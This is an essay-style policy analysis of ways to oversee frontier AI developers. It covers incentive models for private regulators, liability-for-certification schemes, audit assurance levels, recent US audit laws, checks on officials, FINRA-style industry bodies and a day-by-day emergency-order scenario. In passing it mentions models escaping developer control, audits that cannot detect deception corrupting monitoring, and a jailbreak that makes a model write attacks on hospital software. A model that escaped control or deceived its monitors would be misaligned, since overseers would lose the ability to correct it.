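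*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues against the usual hope that private standards bodies will supply the detailed methods for checking AI that governments lack. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a business adopts objectives such as fairness and documents its progress, but decides for itself what the objectives mean in practice. Engineers from industry write most such standards. That did little harm with screw threads, but the public may disagree deeply about what counts as discrimination by an AI system. In a regulatory market, elected governments would make such choices and private regulators would work out the methods.

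The plan depends on outcomes that a government can measure. Suppose the target is no more than one catastrophe per company every 1,000 years. With six frontier developers, a regulator that exactly met the target would see a catastrophe about every 167 years. The government would have to judge regulators by something it can measure more often, such as near misses or the share of simulated attacks that a model's safeguards block, so regulators could improve that number without making a catastrophe less likely.

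A private regulator also needs a reason to look for danger. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to reward regulators, using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy more successful ones. In the model, a careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while a careless one never does. Companies see which kind they face before they decide whether to take risks.

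A bounty pays the regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, pays the regulator in any case but takes the money back if it misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, and companies that behave safely only when they face a careful regulator, the regulators earn:

| Scheme | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
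|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

A careful regulator loses money under the bounty because it deters companies from misbehaving and then has nobody left to catch. In the simulations, regulators therefore stopped investing, and companies behaved as if there were no regulators. Under the vigilant incentive, many regulators became careful in the cases where companies gained from risks that society would want them to avoid, though some still became careless again.

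More generally, the payment g has to satisfy

g > c / (1 − p²)

where c is the extra cost of being careful and p is the careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. If p is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If p is 50 per cent, it has to exceed 1.33 times that cost, because a careless regulator sometimes keeps the money by luck.

The scheme assumes that the government discovers every unsafe company that a regulator missed. If it discovered only a quarter of them, a careless regulator that caught nobody would keep the payment three times in four, and the payment would have to exceed 4 units to make care worthwhile. Licensing private testers therefore doesn't solve the problem for a government that has none of its own, and Bova and colleagues agree that the government would still have to monitor the companies.

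Bova and colleagues also compared the market for private regulators with a government that regulates companies directly at the same detection rate. The government stopped more of the dangerous risk-taking, but it also slowed companies whose risks were worth taking, while private regulators tended to stop investing in those cases. In the basic model, a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. They found that over-regulation matters much less when a disaster does great harm to outsiders, which weakens the case against direct government control.

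The most serious objection to regulatory markets is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. The simulations don't test this, because the model matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to a regulator that will treat them leniently. Random assignment would prevent this, but regulators would then have less reason to compete on price. If the government could tell which regulators were good, it could reward them by sending them more companies.

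### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball builds on Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. A public commission would license private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers and audit them about once a year. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that others cause by misusing their models. Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone network, whose providers generally aren't liable for crimes that customers commit with their services.

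The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm done by a model that escaped from the developer's own tests, so victims of incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 could still sue. Ball would also accept weaker protection, such as a cap at $500 million of damage, or a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove in court.

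Ball proposes a shared penalty to deter companies from seeking a lenient certifying body. If the commission revokes a body's licence for negligence, every company it certified loses its protection from lawsuits, including the careful ones. Suppose a lax body saves a developer $15 million a year in safety work and has a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing its licence. If losing protection would cost the developer $500 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the developer still prefers the lax body. At a 4 per cent chance, the expected loss rises to $20 million and the developer would leave. The deterrent therefore depends on how often the commission investigates. It would also weaken if all the large developers chose the same body, because the commission might be unwilling to expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

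To keep the private bodies independent, Ball suggests requiring their staff to sell any shares in AI developers, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. Under the scheme, if ordinary carelessness in a certified developer's safeguards let someone misuse a model, the people harmed could sue only the misuser, who may have no money. Limiting victims' claims this way might be fair if certification prevented enough harm, but nobody has tested whether it would.

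### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which would give a public-interest group a formal part in regulation. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same right as the regulator to go to court when someone breaks the rules. A company would gain little by persuading an official to ignore a dangerous test result if a third party had the same result and could act on it.

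The argument is largely theoretical, although parts of it have been put into practice. The American Clean Water Act of 1972, for example, lets citizens sue polluters when the government fails to act. Companies might win over the group as well, or its leaders might please their donors by blocking reasonable agreements. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

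For AI, the seat could go to a consumer organisation, a union, a group of university researchers, or an association of hospitals and power companies that would suffer from cyberattacks. Their concerns differ, and a union worried about jobs might use a safety review to slow automation. Organisations that specialise in AI safety have more technical knowledge, but some get money from donors with a stake in a developer. If officials chose the group, they could pick one that never objected. Awarding the seat by open competition for a fixed term would make that harder. Members who saw tests involving hacking or biological weapons would need security clearance.

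### How deep an audit goes

Knowing that a company was audited gives outsiders little idea of how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
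| 2 | Months | Also training and test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | The model's inner workings, training data and any process or employee | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Also inspections of hardware and surprise visits by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

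They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the upper two levels not yet feasible, but thought that with enough investment the third might be ready by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027. The fourth is meant for uses such as verifying a US-China agreement, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

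The rules on independence also become stricter at each level. Auditors at the first level mainly disclose conflicts of interest, the second level adds cooling-off periods and requires auditors to have a range of clients, and the third requires payment from someone other than the company. Protection is therefore weakest at the first level, where auditors rely most on what the company tells them. Payment from outside the company could start at the first level, since a common pool could pay for short audits as easily as for long ones.

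California has focused on who may call themselves an auditor. Its governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* says the laws aim to prevent AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws don't require developers to get an audit, despite the CBS headline. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state. A voluntary second tier gives some organisations a government credential. Under one of the laws, an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability, which resembles Ball's bargain, though Mondaq doesn't describe it as complete protection.

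A registered auditor may not take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. It must keep its records for ten years, which would help a second auditor check them. These rules cover several of the safeguards Brundage and colleagues want at the second level. But Mondaq mentions no common pool, random assignment or limit on income from one client, so a developer could apparently still choose and pay its auditor.

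On 18 September the governor ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing auditors from the credentialed tier inside frontier developers, which would give them much deeper access than they would get in a short outside test.

Illinois's SB 315 makes safety audits compulsory, but requiring an audit does not guarantee a thorough one, since a three-week test and a year of interviews and inspections can both be called audits. A legislature could combine the two states' approaches by requiring audits at a stated level and letting only registered auditors perform them. It would still have to decide who pays those auditors and who can dismiss them.

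## Safeguards that limit officials

An independent auditor can't stop an official from banning a safe model, or from allowing a dangerous one built by an ally. Legislatures usually limit officials by specifying what they must prove, how quickly they must act and who can overrule them. Each limit also makes it a little harder to stop a dangerous model.

### What the official has to show

Criteria written into a statute stop officials from inventing a new kind of danger to target a company they dislike. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress sets narrow criteria. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, near-term risk" of a disaster, meaning over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. The risk would also have to come from a biological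 weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

Officials could not use Anthropic's proposed bill against a chatbot because of its politics. But a model likely to cause $900 million in damage would stay on sale, and so would one that helped someone make a chemical weapon. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls the approach lax. Anthropic says these are sensible policies that it has advocated since June, though the order against two of its models that month gives it an obvious interest. The bill's numerical thresholds also limit officials less than they seem to, because someone still has to judge what is "foreseeable".

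The draft would bar every agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model. Without such a clause, officials could bypass a carefully written AI law by using another law, such as export controls. But if Commerce were slow or too friendly with a dangerous model's developer, no other agency could suspend the model.

If officials publish their tests, developers can check their own scores and compare them with rivals', but they can also train models to pass. Officials could instead publish the method and the threshold but keep the questions secret, as schools do with exams. Outsiders with security clearance could then rerun a sample of the tests to check that officials applied the same threshold to every developer. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) suggests publishing unclassified ratings, giving detailed findings to the developer in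 confidence, and classifying only the details of dangerous abilities. It recommends settling these rules before officials make their first secret finding, because national-security labels are applied more and more widely when nobody has defined them.

Written reasons make it harder for officials to change their justification later. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Writing reasons takes time, since officials' lawyers will want to check every sentence. The rule also doesn't cover informal requests. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, and that the company thought the government had gone too far. If officials had to put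 such requests in writing, a judge or a legislator could at least examine them.

### Deadlines, graded penalties and orders that lapse

If a model goes on sale automatically when a deadline passes, an official can't block it by doing nothing. American merger law has a similar rule. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and can normally complete it after 30 days, unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

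Letting models go on sale when a review deadline passes is risky if the office has too few staff. If 15 models a year need review, one in ten is dangerous, and the office can examine only ten, then five go on sale unexamined each year, including on average one dangerous model every two years. Officials can also evade a deadline by calling applications incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. A law could allow them to do this only once per model, and could send a flagged model to an appeal panel instead of to market when the deadline passes.

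Penalties that rise in steps keep an official from threatening to destroy a company over a minor fault. Ayres and Braithwaite described a pyramid in which regulators begin with persuasion, then use warnings and fines, and suspend or revoke a licence only if those fail. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, similarly suggests giving a model with minor deficiencies provisional certification and a fixed time to repair them. A company may treat the early steps as chances to break the rules unpunished, and some dangers are too serious for a warning, so the law has to let officials skip steps when they can show an immediate threat.

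An emergency order that lapses unless an official renews it can't become permanent through neglect, but renewing it can become a habit. Under a 1976 American law, a president's declaration of national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. An expiry date limits officials much more if someone else has to approve the renewal.

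### Who can overrule the official

An independent panel of experts could hear an appeal within days and would understand a dispute about a hacking test better than most judges. But in the United States, a panel inside the government could lose its members after an unwelcome ruling. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The panel would also need experts who had not recently worked for a developer and did not hope to.

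Federal judges have life tenure, which protects them better from political pressure than other officials. Courts normally review an order after an official has issued it, but under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. Judges can grant temporary orders within hours. They can even do so without hearing the other side, though such orders normally lapse after 14 days. Going to a judge therefore wouldn't necessarily cause a long delay, but a judge who has heard only the government may have little basis for refusing.

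Reports to the legislature can reveal patterns that no single case would show. If officials had to list every order, its length, its legal ground and its outcome, legislators could see whether the government's critics had waited longer than its supporters. Congress couldn't easily act on what it found, because *INS v. Chadha* (1983) bars it from cancelling executive decisions without passing a law. Reports also matter less when the president's party controls Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate AI more actively. Classified reports, however, might reach only a few members.

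### Testing, buying and promoting

An agency that wants to buy a model may overlook its faults, or exaggerate them to bargain for better terms. If its job is also to promote the industry, a bad test result embarrasses it. Officials who run the president's AI policy may want results that suit the policy. Each of the four bodies below faces at least one of these pressures.

| Body | Where it sits | Its power over a model | Roles that could conflict with testing |
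|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The British science and technology department | Tests by agreement and can't block a release | The department seeks AI investment and has made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services |
| CAISI | The US Commerce Department | Tests by agreement and can't block a release | The department promotes American industry and runs export controls |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission can test, restrict and fine | The Office also encourages businesses to adopt AI |
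| Super Intelligence Force | A group reporting to the president and his chief of staff | Runs no tests but coordinates agencies with power over developers | It has to keep America ahead in AI, and one of its leaders is a senior Pentagon technology official |

UK AISI and CAISI work alongside government bodies whose aims may conflict with theirs, but they have little power to abuse. The EU AI Office combines more roles, though developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. The Force is in the most political position. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Trump instructing the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The Force's political position makes it a poor place for safety tests, although a president needs somebody to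 coordinate the agencies.

The Justice Department mixes roles in a similar way. According to National Law Review, its AI task force recommends which cases prosecutors should prioritize and also advises on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force asks the department's divisions to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. This may prevent duplicated work, but it also gives officials whose job includes promoting AI early notice of cases against companies they want to succeed.

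Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, rejects the idea that promoting an industry conflicts with keeping it safe. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he says that America promoted aviation and aviation safety together, and that the SEC, which he once chaired, helped companies raise money while protecting investors. The SEC example is fair, but the aviation example is weaker because Congress removed promoting air travel from the FAA's duties in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people and critics said that promotion conflicted with safety.

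Nuclear power is the classic case for separation. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. By the early 1970s some of the commission's own researchers doubted that the emergency cooling systems in reactors would work, and critics accused it of playing down these doubts. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to a separate agency.

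Many regulatory staff moved to the new commission and kept their habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced regulation. Others later complained that a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power had too little reason to approve reactors quickly. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The split removed an open conflict of duties, but it's weak evidence that separation alone makes a regulator strict or fair.

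Thomas would separate CAISI's testing of frontier models from its work on standards and make the testing unit the core of a new supervisor. He would keep the supervisor in the Commerce Department, where it would still work alongside people whose job is to help the industry. He thinks putting it in a different department would change little, since any supervisor now follows the party in power.

Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes combining regulatory functions rather than separating them. Under the plan described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a single authority would approve smaller AI companies, check their compliance and manage federal tests, while Congress would vote on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. A single authority would avoid gaps between agencies, but voting on each large company would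 invite political deals unrelated to safety. American states granted most corporate charters by legislative vote in the early nineteenth century, and moved to general rules partly because of favouritism and bribery.

### An industry body under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a private non-profit body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who must belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished.

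In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was helping develop a plan for a similar AI regulator under the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook. Developers had complained about improvised restrictions, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published his own version of the idea. In October, Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might let industry leaders set up such an organisation for safety and security standards.

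The arrangement limits officials because FINRA's own staff inspect brokers and bring most cases. An SEC official who wants to punish a broker for its politics has to persuade FINRA or use the SEC's powers openly. Thomas would give an AI body similar protection. Its board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A company could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. A levy on computing providers would pay for staff. Thomas expects each employee to cost about $1 million a year, far more than a government can normally offer.

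In return, companies regain much of the power to write their own rules. FINRA has 12 public governors and ten from the industry. It oversees about 3,000 firms, so no small group can easily dominate it. Ten industry seats on an AI board would outnumber today's leading developers. Thomas would have developers elect the industry governors and would keep independent members, who are meant to restrain the companies, in the majority. But a candidate for an independent seat would need support from a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones. Thomas wants independent members whom companies respect, but if there were ten industry governors, five could veto any candidate who seemed too strict.

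In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor after an investigation found that the dealers it policed had too much influence over it. The body then gave outsiders more seats and spent more on enforcement. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz had found in 1994 that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC corrected the problem only after these two outsiders had found it in public price data, and an AI regulator's test results would be much harder for outsiders to study.

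Bessent told Congress in September, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The plan he helped develop would give the labs a larger part in setting standards, so the board's design matters a great deal. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes from financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

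Frazier expects the government to take over much of the work anyway. When Congress first regulated stock exchanges in 1934, it mostly left them to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. In 1975, after gaps in the exchanges' performance had become clear, Congress gave the SEC far more power over their rules and punishments. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body trying to bar a developer from the market might face the same obstacle, which would take away the speed that is one of the main reasons to create such a body.

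Frazier would instead charter several specialised private bodies, each under an agency that knows its subject, and leave suspensions and other coercive decisions to the government. This would prevent one board or one official from controlling everything. He admits that developers might look for the most lenient body, a danger that also arises with competing private regulators.

Some lawyers object to private regulators such as FINRA. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation in Washington, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law through people whom neither the president nor Congress appointed. Thomas values the private board because a president can't dismiss it. If the courts accept WLF's argument, Congress can't use such a board to shield safety decisions from politics, at least if the board has power to enforce the law.

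### An emergency order, day by day

Suppose Congress has passed a law with most of these limits. On a Monday morning, a researcher shows the government's testers how to get around a newly released model's safeguards and make it write working attacks on hospital software. The developer earns $2 million a day from the model.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The testers reproduce the attack within hours. An official suspends the model, names the legal ground and gives the developer the evidence in confidence. |
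| 1 | The official delivers written reasons and publishes a notice without technical details. The developer may propose a milder measure, such as blocking all requests about hacking. |
| 3 | A separate team repeats the test without seeing the earlier result. The developer files its answer. |
| 5 | A panel with security clearance hears both sides. It can lift, narrow or renew the order. |
| 7 | The order lapses unless the panel has renewed it, for 14 days at most. |
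| 10 | The developer submits a repaired version. |
| 12 | The model returns to the market unless the testers have shown that the repair fails. |
| 21 | A renewed order lapses. Only a judge can extend it. |
| 30 | The official reports the case to Congress. |

The official can act on the first day, before any hearing. If the attack would cause $100 million in damage a day, waiting for the panel would cost $500 million. If the official is wrong and the panel lifts the order on day 5, the developer loses about $10 million. An 18-day ban, about as long as the one in June, would cost it $36 million. A developer that repairs a real fault by day 10 loses $24 million.

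Anthropic's draft could be slower at the start because it would give outside evaluators up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. At $100 million of damage a day, a report made at the deadline would come after $300 million of damage, and the department would still have to go to a judge.

Even with these limits, the official could harm a company for five days, which is long enough to spoil a launch. When the order ended, the official could issue another over a different fault, which a determined tester can nearly always find. Requiring a judge's approval for a second order against the same model within six months would make this harder. The procedure also depends on testers being able to reproduce an attack within hours. If they can't, the law could allow a 48-hour suspension on weaker evidence.

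### Where the safeguards conflict

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the industry | Testers and officials who favour companies they know | Expertise, since many specialists work for developers | Well-paid public testers with long careers |
| Narrow discretion | Favouritism and pretexts | Developers can stay just within the rule, and new dangers fall outside it | Short emergency powers for dangers the law doesn't list |
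| Secrecy about tests | Help for attackers, and models trained to pass | Outsiders can't see unequal treatment | Review by outsiders with security clearance |
| Appeals | Mistaken or abusive bans | Delay, and an advantage for companies with good lawyers | A quick hearing that a company can manage without lawyers |

The cost of an appeal can deter small companies more than large ones. Suppose an appeal costs $2 million and has an even chance of shortening a ban by 20 days. A developer that earns $2 million a day expects to save $20 million, so it will appeal. A start-up that earns $50,000 a day expects to save only $500,000, so it will accept the ban even if it thinks the official is wrong. Repaying companies that win their appeals wouldn't be enough to change this, because the start-up would still have an even chance of losing and paying $2 million, an expected cost of $1 million.
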